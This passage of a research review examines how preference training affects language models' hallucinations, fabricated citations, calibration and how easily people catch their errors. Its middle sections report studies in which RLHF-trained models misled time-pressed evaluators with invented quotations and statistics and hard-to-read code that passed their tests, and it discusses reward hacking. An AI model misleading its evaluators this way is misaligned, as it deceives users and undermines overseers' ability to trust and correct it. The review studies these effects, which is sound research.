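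#### Questions answered from memory

The researchers tested factuality with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. People rated the models' free-form answers for truthfulness and informativeness. In the paper's introduction, the researchers report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the gains "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

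The test put GPT-3 at a disadvantage because the benchmark's creators had selected some of the questions for being hard for it. InstructGPT still did better on the remaining questions, but its lead was a couple of percentage points smaller. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT tended to give true but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more likely to state a falsehood confidently. Schulman's argument predicts this behaviour, but the comparison does not show whether SFT or the preference labels produced it.

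InstructGPT may do better partly because GPT-3 was not built to follow instructions. In 85% of comparisons, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. That fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a prefix designed to make it follow instructions. These figures measure overall preference, not truthfulness, but they show how much a baseline's results can depend on its prompt.

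InstructGPT also still answered questions as if their false premises were true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer cited invented expert theories that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, though it added that no hard evidence supports them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. They also found that the model hedged too much on simple questions, partly, they think, because they had told annotators to reward openness about uncertainty. In the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues studied, hedged answers tend to be less preferred, so the instructions may affect whether annotators favor hedging.

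### A multiple-choice test at each stage

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite on TruthfulQA. They trained three open Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 7B on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. They tested each model before training, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. Their comparison of stages is cleaner than InstructGPT's because both PPO and DPO started from the same SFT model.

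Accuracy fell by an average of 25% from the pretrained models to the preference-trained ones, and SFT caused most of the fall. The 25% is almost certainly relative to the starting accuracy, so a fall from 40% to 30% would count as 25%. The paper reports its other changes this way, describing a drop in errors on an ethics test from 56.8% to about 39% as a 31% improvement.

Li and colleagues used the benchmark's multiple-choice version, in which a model chooses from four or five answers, only one of them correct. This format makes scoring exact and lets researchers ask every version of a model the same questions. It also gives no credit for persuasive style, so a model cannot raise its score by making its errors harder to notice.

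The multiple-choice format also misses much of what matters about hallucination. The model only chooses among claims that someone else has written, and it gets no credit for abstaining or hedging. A model might pick the wrong option but say "I'm not sure" in conversation, or pick the right one but add invented details when it answers in its own words. TruthfulQA also concentrates on misconceptions, which are only one kind of falsehood. A model that stops repeating popular myths may still invent a prizewinner or a date.

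Fine-tuning can also change which option a model picks without changing its factual knowledge, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with options B and C. Guessing on TruthfulQA gives an accuracy of about 20% to 25%, and small models may not score far above that, so a change in how they choose options could greatly affect their measured accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tested the models on stereotypes and morality. After training, the models agreed with stereotypes much more often, which counted against them. They also got better at recognising immoral actions, but every action in that test was immoral, so a model could get a perfect score by always saying yes. A greater tendency to say yes would explain both results without any change in values. The researchers suggest sycophancy as an explanation for the increased agreement with stereotypes.

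The SFT data may also explain the fall in accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the models to imitate the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset, which were written by another language model. Schulman and Goldberg warned about this kind of imitation.

According to the argument for reinforcement learning, preference training should then have repaired some of the damage. Neither PPO nor DPO restored the models' original accuracy. This is weak evidence against the argument, because Anthropic had not expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking.

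### Fabricated citations

Naboulsi used a test closer to ordinary hallucination, in which models write their own answers and can invent the sources they cite. He preregistered the study, publishing his predictions and methods before collecting any answers. It covers 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third about real but little-cited works, and a third about works that do not exist.

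The main analysis uses three series of open models. Two are versions of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the third is the institute's own OLMo 2. Each series has a pretrained model, an SFT model, a DPO model and a final release. Every model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. One prompt contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two citations, a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, or a request for a long answer with no mention of sources.

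An automated pipeline extracted the citations and searched for them in databases of papers and court opinions. Because databases are incomplete, a language model with web search then checked the citations that the databases had not confirmed. A citation of a real work with the wrong year counted as real, but one that paired a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, so answers without citations did not.

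On questions about little-cited works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the pretrained models to 56.7% for the final ones. These figures apply only to this group of questions, although the abstract presents them as a rise "across the board". Fabrication also rose steeply for the other two groups.

The low starting figure does not mean that pretrained models were careful. They rarely cited anything, as the table shows.

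| Share of answers with at least one citation | Pretrained | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

A model that ignores a request for sources scores as honest on this measure. Training therefore changed, in part, how often the model answered in the requested form.

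#### The effect of the prompt

Asking for citations lowered the fabrication rate from 9.0% to 0.8% among the pretrained models but raised it from 34.2% to 73.7% among the models with SFT or further training. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points.

The study included the prompt for a long answer because longer answers have more room for citations. The trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers to that prompt, compared with 74% when asked for citations, so length explains only part of the effect.

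Naboulsi later added three more models, and the difference fell slightly to 41.5 points. The trained models behaved much as before, but one new pretrained model, Qwen2.5-72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations. The increase among trained models is therefore better supported than the decrease among pretrained ones.

The measurement adds some uncertainty. The database check alone matched a person's labels on only 46% of a sample, and only one person did the labelling. The check had also wrongly accepted some citations as real, so Naboulsi had those re-examined and reported results with and without the correction. The correction changes the size of the result but not its direction. For the first twelve models, the difference is 47.8 points with the correction and 33.5 without it.

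The prompt could also reduce citations. The share of answers with citations fell from 68% with the plain question to 32% when models were told that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, so training alone does not determine how readily a model offers sources. These figures include the pretrained models and do not measure how many of the missing citations would have been fabricated.

#### A prediction that failed

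Naboulsi wanted to distinguish between two explanations for fabricated citations. A model may be unable to recall a source, or training may have rewarded it for answers that look well sourced, a form of reward hacking. He predicted that if rewards were responsible, fabrication would rise most steeply for little-cited works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to recall it.

The study did not find the predicted extra rise for little-cited works. With twelve models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and with fifteen it was slightly negative. The study could have missed a real effect, since it had a 73% chance of detecting one of the predicted size with twelve models and an 83% chance with fifteen.

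This result counts against Naboulsi's specific prediction more than against reward hacking in general. Rewarding a model for the number of citations would encourage it to cite more on every kind of question, which could produce a similar rise on all of them. Naboulsi also built a simple scorer that used only surface features of citations and did not check whether the citations existed. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer higher than the pretrained model's in about 86% of pairs, mainly because that answer had more citations.

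The scorer shows what a careless evaluator could reward, but it isn't evidence of what these models' developers rewarded. Anthropic's workers often preferred answers with dead links, which is some evidence that human annotators can be careless in this way. But a model that has learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because he did not change the reward during training.

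#### What preference training added

Most of the increase in fabrication happened by the end of SFT. DPO increased it somewhat further, and the last stage barely changed it. Compared with the pretrained models, the odds of an answer containing a fabricated citation were 10.0 times higher after SFT, 17.1 times higher after DPO and 17.0 times higher in the final models. If a pretrained model fabricated a citation in 5% of its answers, these ratios would imply about 35% after SFT and 47% after DPO.

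The 47.8-point difference does not isolate the effect of DPO, because it groups the SFT models with all the later ones. The comparison between SFT and DPO within each series is more informative, but DPO also increased the number of citations per answer by 53% to 75%. An answer with more citations is more likely to contain a fake one, even if each citation is just as reliable as before. If 30% of citations were fake and the errors were independent, an answer with one citation would have a 30% chance of containing a fake one, and an answer with two would have a 51% chance. DPO may therefore have led the models to cite more without making any single citation less reliable.

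The study also did not examine who or what supplied the preferences, so the result does not isolate the effect of human labels. In this case, preference training failed to undo a tendency to produce fake citations that had largely appeared during SFT. Labels that reliably penalised fake citations should have lowered the rate.

The models do seem to have a signal to learn from. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. On new questions, the classifier separated fabricated citations from real ones with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. His measure of question difficulty did not explain this result. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Neither result shows that the model knows a citation is fake, but the first suggests that a reward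 could in principle teach it to fabricate fewer citations.

### Does a source in the prompt explain the difference?

Annotators can check a summary more easily than a citation. If ease of checking determines whether preference training helps, models should improve more on tasks with a supplied source than on questions they answer from memory.

| Comparison | Source supplied | Baseline | Who or what found the errors | Result |
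|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Yes | SFT | Annotators | More accurate |
| Ouyang and colleagues, closed-domain tasks | Yes | Pretrained | Annotators | Hallucination rate halved |
| Ouyang and colleagues, TruthfulQA | No | Pretrained | People rating free answers | More truthful, except the smallest model |
| Li and colleagues, TruthfulQA | No | Pretrained | Answer key | Less accurate, mostly after SFT |
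| Naboulsi, citations | No | Pretrained | Databases and a language model | More fabrication, mostly after SFT |

The results partly fit this explanation. Both tasks with a supplied source improved, and two of the three without one got worse. The exception is TruthfulQA, where InstructGPT improved through the same training that improved its performance on closed-domain tasks. Annotators' labels can therefore improve answers from memory too, perhaps because many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are well known enough to recognise without a source.

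The five results also divide by how the answers were judged. Models improved in the three tests where people judged the answers and got worse in the two that used an answer key or an automated check. People may have missed more of the trained models' errors, but the two groups of tests differ in other ways too. All three improvements come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which it trained with closely supervised annotators, while both declines come from outside researchers' tests of open models. The OpenAI results are also older, and they compare the trained models with ones that were bad at following instructions.

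Five comparisons cannot separate these explanations. Only three of the studies allow a comparison before and after preference training with SFT already in place, and their results differ. Stiennon and colleagues found better accuracy in summaries, Li and colleagues found that most of the harm came before the preference stage, and Naboulsi found somewhat more fabrication after that stage. The evidence that preference labels themselves reduce false statements is therefore good for summaries that annotators could check against a source, but much weaker for facts the model must supply from memory.

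## Does preference training make the remaining errors harder to notice?

An error count does not measure how easy the errors are to catch. Preference training could halve the number of false statements but leave mostly the ones people miss, or it could keep the number the same and make each one more convincing. Either way, the false approval rate would rise, and annotators would find the remaining errors harder to label.

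Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with human evaluators. They distinguish what developers want (here, a correct answer), what a person with limited time approves, and the training score, which approximates that approval. When a model exploits only the training score, people can usually see that its output is bad. The incoherent text that Ziegler and colleagues expected from an unconstrained policy would be an example. The problem is more serious if the same behavior also wins people's approval. Since the evaluators take no part in training, this can happen only if they share a weakness with the training score.

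### People's verdicts before and after training

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers so they could check the evaluators' verdicts. In QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the model gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picks one and argues for it. In APPS, a programming benchmark, the model writes a Python program. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

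Wen and colleagues started with fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B for QuALITY and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for APPS, then trained them further with PPO, using three rewards. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of whether an argued answer was correct, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. No large enough set of human judgements existed for APPS. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. The correlation between this rule's verdicts and the evaluators' was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. Only the Chatbot Arena reward came from preference labels in the strict sense.

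For QuALITY, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage on the screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

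RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts considerably.

| | QuALITY, correctness judgements | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | APPS, two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

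The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. In the first column, the evaluators did worse than random guessing after the model was trained.

Carelessness does not explain the evaluators' extra mistakes. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators in each set-up made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The APPS result is the least certain statistically because it rests on ten people.

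The evaluators had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes most people over ten minutes. Even before RLHF, they approved more than 40% of the wrong QuALITY answers. The experiment therefore shows how people judge answers when they have the evidence but too little time to read it properly, as is probably common in paid annotation.

### What misled the evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments alongside the answers. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions of the model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The original model gave a general argument about subscriptions and fees, while the trained model gave what looked like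 quotations from the passage, with named economists and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The researchers classify this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator approved the trained model's answer, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

Other arguments supported the wrong answer with real fragments picked from the passage, which could mislead even an evaluator who went back to check. The trained model was also more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which people spotted easily, and it made cruder mistakes about cause and effect.

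On APPS, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

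Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Such classifiers had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but on their own model the classifier did little better than guessing. They concluded that misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally, as in their experiment, may differ from the kind researchers build on purpose.

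### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They reran the QuALITY training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and again the reward rose while accuracy slipped. But each trained model chose a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which its developers had not known.

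The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for 86% to 88% of the examples it judged that they did not. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage. So the model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, but training could still make the argument sound more convincing.

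The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and programs could be at most 384 tokens long. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to follow.

They then fixed the Chatbot Arena version of the QuALITY experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

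In another run, they kept the new model and the new prompt but reintroduced the fault by leaving the text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve. But the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The new model or the new prompt must account for that difference, and the team did not test them separately. This result does not fit their claim that the reward hacking in the original was "entirely due" to the missing information. They also define reward hacking narrowly, requiring accuracy to fall. A model that stayed at chance while its arguments grew more persuasive would not count, although that is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

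The re-examination covers one of the three set-ups, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. It uses no human evaluators.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limits on information were part of the design. They said that a person with little time cannot check a long article either, and that the human judges whose verdicts trained one of the reward models had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help, and that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither limit. In a published reply, Wen and colleagues add that popular training software also truncates text, that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have the same problem, and that whether an effect counts as intended is a matter of degree.

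The reply is more persuasive about the reward model than about the model being trained. Annotators often judge claims without seeing the evidence, so a reward learned from their labels could well fail to distinguish true claims from false ones. But a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a story would give it the story.

The fault does make the experiment resemble a situation that matters a great deal for hallucination. When a user asks about an obscure fact, the model may not know the answer and the annotator may have no practical way to check it. The QuALITY model was in that position for most questions, and it had no option to abstain. Its behaviour on those questions is some evidence of what preference training does to answers that neither the model nor the annotator can verify.

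### What the human results still show

Nobody has disputed that the evaluators approved more wrong answers after training. Those results show that a model trained on scores assigned without a way to check the truth can learn to mislead people, even if nobody designed it to. They do not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or how large it would be. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effect sizes are probably inflated. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. The best-known case is the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

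No one has rerun a corrected version of the APPS experiment, though the missing text affected a smaller share of its examples. But its reward was a fixed rule based on two easy tests, so the result tells us more about what happens when a checker tries only simple cases than about preference labels.

The repaired QuALITY experiment also leaves open whether the remaining errors became harder to notice. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how many of those a person would have approved. The error rate and the share of errors that people would approve can move in opposite directions, as a hypothetical example shows.

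A hypothetical model is right half of the time, and it writes a fifth of its right answers and a fifth of its wrong ones persuasively. People approve 70% of persuasive falsehoods and 30% of plain ones. The reward model gives a persuasive answer 1 extra point. With $\beta=0.5$, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a persuasive answer over a plain one by about 7.4, as in the Nobel example. The middle column below shows the results if the reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. The last column shows the results if a true answer also gets 1 extra point.

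| | Before training | Reward blind to truth | Reward that also favours truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Wrong answers that are persuasive | 20% | 65% | 65% |
| False approval rate | 38% | 56% | 56% |
| Answers that are wrong and approved | 19% | 28% | 7% |

The false approval rate rises by the same amount in both cases, because any reward for persuasive style applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. Giving the reward model the story may have moved the QuALITY experiment from the middle column to the last one. Far fewer falsehoods would then get past users, but a developer who relied on annotators to find the remaining errors would still have a harder time than before.

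The actual figures support the same conclusion. The repaired model gets 28% of answers wrong. If its wrong answers were as convincing as those in the original experiment, people would approve 70.2% of them, or a wrong answer on about 20% of questions. With the starting model, 51% of answers are wrong and people approve 46.7% of those, which comes to about 24% of questions. The repaired training would leave users with more undetected errors than they had at the start only if they approved more than 85% of the repaired model's wrong answers.

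InstructGPT's measured hallucination rate on closed-domain tasks was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how much of that improvement could come from annotators missing more errors. In the largest drop on QuALITY, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35% after preference training. If OpenAI's annotators had caught the same shares of hallucinations, the true rates would be about 69% for GPT-3 and 60% for InstructGPT, a reduction of about an eighth instead of about a half. Their detection rate probably fell by less, since they were closely supervised and nobody had hidden the source text from the reward model.

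### Confidence as a warning sign

Someone who cannot check a statement can still look for signs that the model is unsure of it, but this works only if the model is reasonably well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of confidence: the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by another. A chat user sees only the words and the behaviour, while a developer can also use token probabilities, for example to hold back doubtful answers automatically.

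Preference training can spoil all three. Reward models score plain statements higher than hedged ones, which affects the words. The best-known early evidence about token probabilities is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a model that was well calibrated before reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report as finding that RLHF made calibration worse, and add that this can happen even when accuracy improves.

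The formula for the optimal policy suggests one way this could happen. A well-calibrated model might give 60% to one date for an event and 40% to another, and in such cases the first date would be right about 60% of the time. If annotators tend to believe the first date, whether or not it is right, the reward model may score it higher by 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds go from 1.5 to about 11, so the model now gives the first date a probability of 92%, although such dates are still right only about 60% of the time.

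Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports all list results on many capability and safety tests, but none gives a calibration figure. The researchers describe this as an illustration, not a full survey, and say they may have missed isolated cases. Outsiders therefore know less about the calibration of these models than they knew about GPT-4's.

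### Near-certain errors at each stage of training

Open models let outsiders measure calibration for themselves. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 short factual questions to open models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, before and after their developers had fine-tuned them. As a measure of confidence they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer:

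$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the probability the model gave a token, given the question $x$ and the preceding tokens. An answer counted as a confident error if it was wrong and $\bar p$ was at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these and agreed with the automatic scoring on 98.6%.

Across five pairs of models, the fine-tuned version made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the pretrained one. The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper gives conflicting counts. For pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it reports 38 confident errors in one table, figures that add up to 23 in another, and 63 in a third. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in one place and 10-fold in another. The tables also conflict on whether fine-tuning raised or lowered accuracy, but they all show a large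 rise in confident errors.

The test of the Tülu 3 8B series, which also appeared in Naboulsi's citation study, is more useful here because it separates the training stages. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length does not distort the comparison. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
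|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Final | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

A calibrated model should be wrong in at most 5% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 95% or more. Only the pretrained model meets this standard. The number of confident errors rose from 63 to 852, but this count alone overstates the change because the later models also assigned high probabilities to many more correct answers. About 87% of the final model's confident answers were correct, so high confidence remained a fairly good sign that an answer was right.

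SFT multiplied the confident errors by about four, and DPO multiplied them by another 2.4. They rose a further 37% in the last stage, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check and uses no preferences. So preference training added to overconfidence here, but so did the stages before and after it.

The other series in the comparison, Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Its confident errors went from 186 in the pretrained model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. Huang and colleagues attribute the low SFT count to answer length. The SFT model answered in full sentences, whose wording can vary even when confidence in the answer is high, and this lowers its average confidence. With a looser threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the pretrained one. Zephyr's preference data also came from AI feedback, so its results don't test the effect of human labels.

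#### Why the preference loss favours certainty

Huang and colleagues attribute part of this increase to the DPO loss. In the notation used earlier, let $m=s(y_w)-s(y_l)$ be the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as $m$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

This depends on all the labels for a pair agreeing. When a share $q$ of annotators prefers $y_w$, the best-fitting gap is again $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is finite when annotators disagree. But a pair with only one label always looks unanimous, even if the annotator almost chose the other answer. A model that generalises across similar pairs will recover some of the disagreement, so the problem should be worst when training repeats the same pairs many times.

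An experiment on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model fits this expectation. The model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, 1,630 after one pass over a set of preference pairs, and 2,409 after eight passes, when its accuracy had dropped from 47.6% to 43.8%. The researchers then put a ceiling on $m$, setting it lower when the starting model was unsure. With the ceiling, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes, and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. A single pass did almost no harm with or without the ceiling, so the missing ceiling may not explain much of the rise in the Tülu 3 series.

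#### What a reader would see

Huang and colleagues did not test whether people notice confident errors, and chatbot users do not see token probabilities. Users can, however, check an answer by asking again. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai three different dates for his birthday, and the inconsistency was a reason to doubt them. But asking again would often have failed to expose the confident errors that Huang and colleagues studied. They sampled ten answers to each question on which a fine-tuned model had made such an error, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and in 68.4% of cases the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

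Automatic methods based on repeated answers had the same difficulty. One of them, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers vary in meaning. It scored 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones for pretrained models, but only 0.51, about chance level, for fine-tuned ones. Telling a fine-tuned Llama model to express uncertainty removed only 5.6% of its confident errors, but over a third of its confident correct answers.

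Classifiers trained on activations from Mistral 7B's middle and late layers could separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with scores of about 0.75 to 0.81. Ten passes of DPO barely changed these scores, so the information was still in the network. Wen and colleagues got almost no signal from a classifier on their own model, but theirs was meant to detect flawed programs, so the results are not directly comparable.

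### When the reward is correctness itself

If errors became harder to notice only because reward models give higher scores to persuasive or confident writing, rewarding only correctness should avoid the problem. Wen and colleagues tried this in an extra experiment. Models trained on the true answers became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of models trained on the imitation rewards.

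Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied the same question in models that answer questions about images, comparing the trained model with its starting model. To see which errors people miss, they had 65 volunteers judge whether statements matched an image. Five people judged each statement, with a 20-second limit. An error was "obvious" if at least four of the five caught it, such as calling a cloudy sky clear. It was "elusive" if at most two caught it, or if three did and the typical response took over 12 seconds. An example is calling a boat wooden when the picture does not show what it is made of. These are faithfulness errors, and the evidence needed to judge them is always on the screen.

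The team then trained three models with reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, rewarding only correct answers. The accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, the model they later tested with people, rose from 53.4% to 80.6% on the items with obvious errors and from 32.7% to 56.8% on those with elusive errors. Training removed about 58% of its mistakes on the obvious items but only 36% on the elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were the kind people miss.

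For the human test, the original and trained models described the same images, and the researchers picked 100 sentences with errors from each model. Ten people judged whether the sentences matched the images, without knowing which model had written them. They caught 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's, and took slightly longer to judge the trained model's sentences.

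The test used only 100 sentences, so a ten-point difference could partly depend on which ones the researchers picked. The reported rates also cover only sentences with an error, so they don't show how often people rejected correct ones. The direction of the difference fits the accuracy figures, which come from a separate set of questions. It also need not conflict with Wen and colleagues' result, since they compared rewarding correctness with using worse rewards, while Pang and colleagues compared the model with an earlier version of itself.

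This reward did not favour a persuasive style, and the scoring treated every wrong answer alike. The errors that people could easily see seem to have been easier for the model to unlearn. Preference labels should strengthen this selection, because annotators cannot penalise an error they have missed. For example, if half of a model's errors are obvious and people catch 90% of them, half are elusive and people catch 30% of them, and training removes each kind at the rate people catch it, then 60% of all errors disappear. People would have caught 60% of the original errors but would catch only 37.5% of those that remain, even though no individual error has become more convincing.

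Pang and colleagues also tried to counteract the selection by penalising wrong answers more heavily on items that fewer volunteers had judged correctly. This raised accuracy on the elusive items to 65.1%, and people caught 77.2% of the errors in the resulting model's descriptions, a higher share than in the original model's.

As in the repaired QuALITY experiment, errors can become harder to notice while the total number of unnoticed errors falls. Multiplying each model's error rate on the test questions by the share of errors people missed gives about 12% for the original model, 9% after training on correctness alone and 5% with the heavier penalties. These figures are rough because the error rates come from questions and the detection rates from descriptions, but they suggest that rewarding correctness helped users even though it made the remaining errors harder to notice. The heavier penalties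 helped more, but the researchers could set them only because they already knew which statements were false and had measured how often people missed them.

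## Can labels be collected in a way that catches more errors?

Developers who rely on annotators lack the list of known falsehoods that Pang and colleagues could penalise, but they can change the annotators' task, show them more evidence, hire people who know the subject, or ask for the verdict later. Researchers have tried all four, and each deals with only some of the reasons people miss errors, such as a lack of knowledge or time, or a tone that makes an answer seem right.

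### Marking the false sentence

An ordinary preference label doesn't show which part of an answer decided the choice. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark the faulty parts instead. The researchers used factual questions that take several sentences to answer, and gave both the model and the annotators Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts.

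Each annotator read one answer and highlighted any words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any that the passages contradicted or did not support. They also noted missing information. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, one model wrote that Arthur Meighen held the office from 1920 to 1926. One of the passages mentions his heavy defeat in the 1921 election, so a careful reader can mark those dates as wrong and leave the correct sentence about his predecessor unmarked.

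The researchers trained three reward models on the marks, for relevance, factuality and completeness. The factuality model reads the passages and the answer and gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. Apart from the usual drift penalty, the reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y)=0.3\sum_i r_{\text{rel}}(i)+0.5\sum_j r_{\text{fact}}(j)+0.3\,r_{\text{comp}}(y),$$

where $i$ counts clause-length pieces of the answer and $j$ counts its sentences. PPO receives each score at the point in the answer where it applies, so the model gets a direct signal about which sentence was at fault.

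In a human evaluation on 200 questions, this model made fewer factual errors than both the SFT model it started from and a model trained with ordinary RLHF on overall preferences from the same annotators. But ordinary RLHF also greatly reduced factual errors, though it made irrelevance and repetition worse. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore did not depend on marking spans. Annotators had the passages in both cases. As with Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, overall preferences can improve faithfulness when people can check it.

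An automatic measure ranked the models in the same order. The share of sentences without a predicted error was 74.9% for the SFT model, 78.1% after ordinary RLHF and 81.6% after training on marked spans. However, these predictions came from the factuality reward model, which the span-trained model had been trained to score well on. When people compared whole answers from the two RLHF models on 200 questions, they preferred the span-trained model's answer on 61 (30.5%) and the other's on 49 (24.5%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

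The best evidence for a separate factuality reward comes from an experiment that removed it. When the model was trained with only the relevance and completeness rewards, 64.0% of its sentences on a set of development questions had no predicted error, compared with 73.5% for the SFT model. One answer put the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, a wrecked cruise ship, at about $2 billion. In the passage, that is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation for victims. An annotator who searched the passage for the figure would find it and might stop checking.

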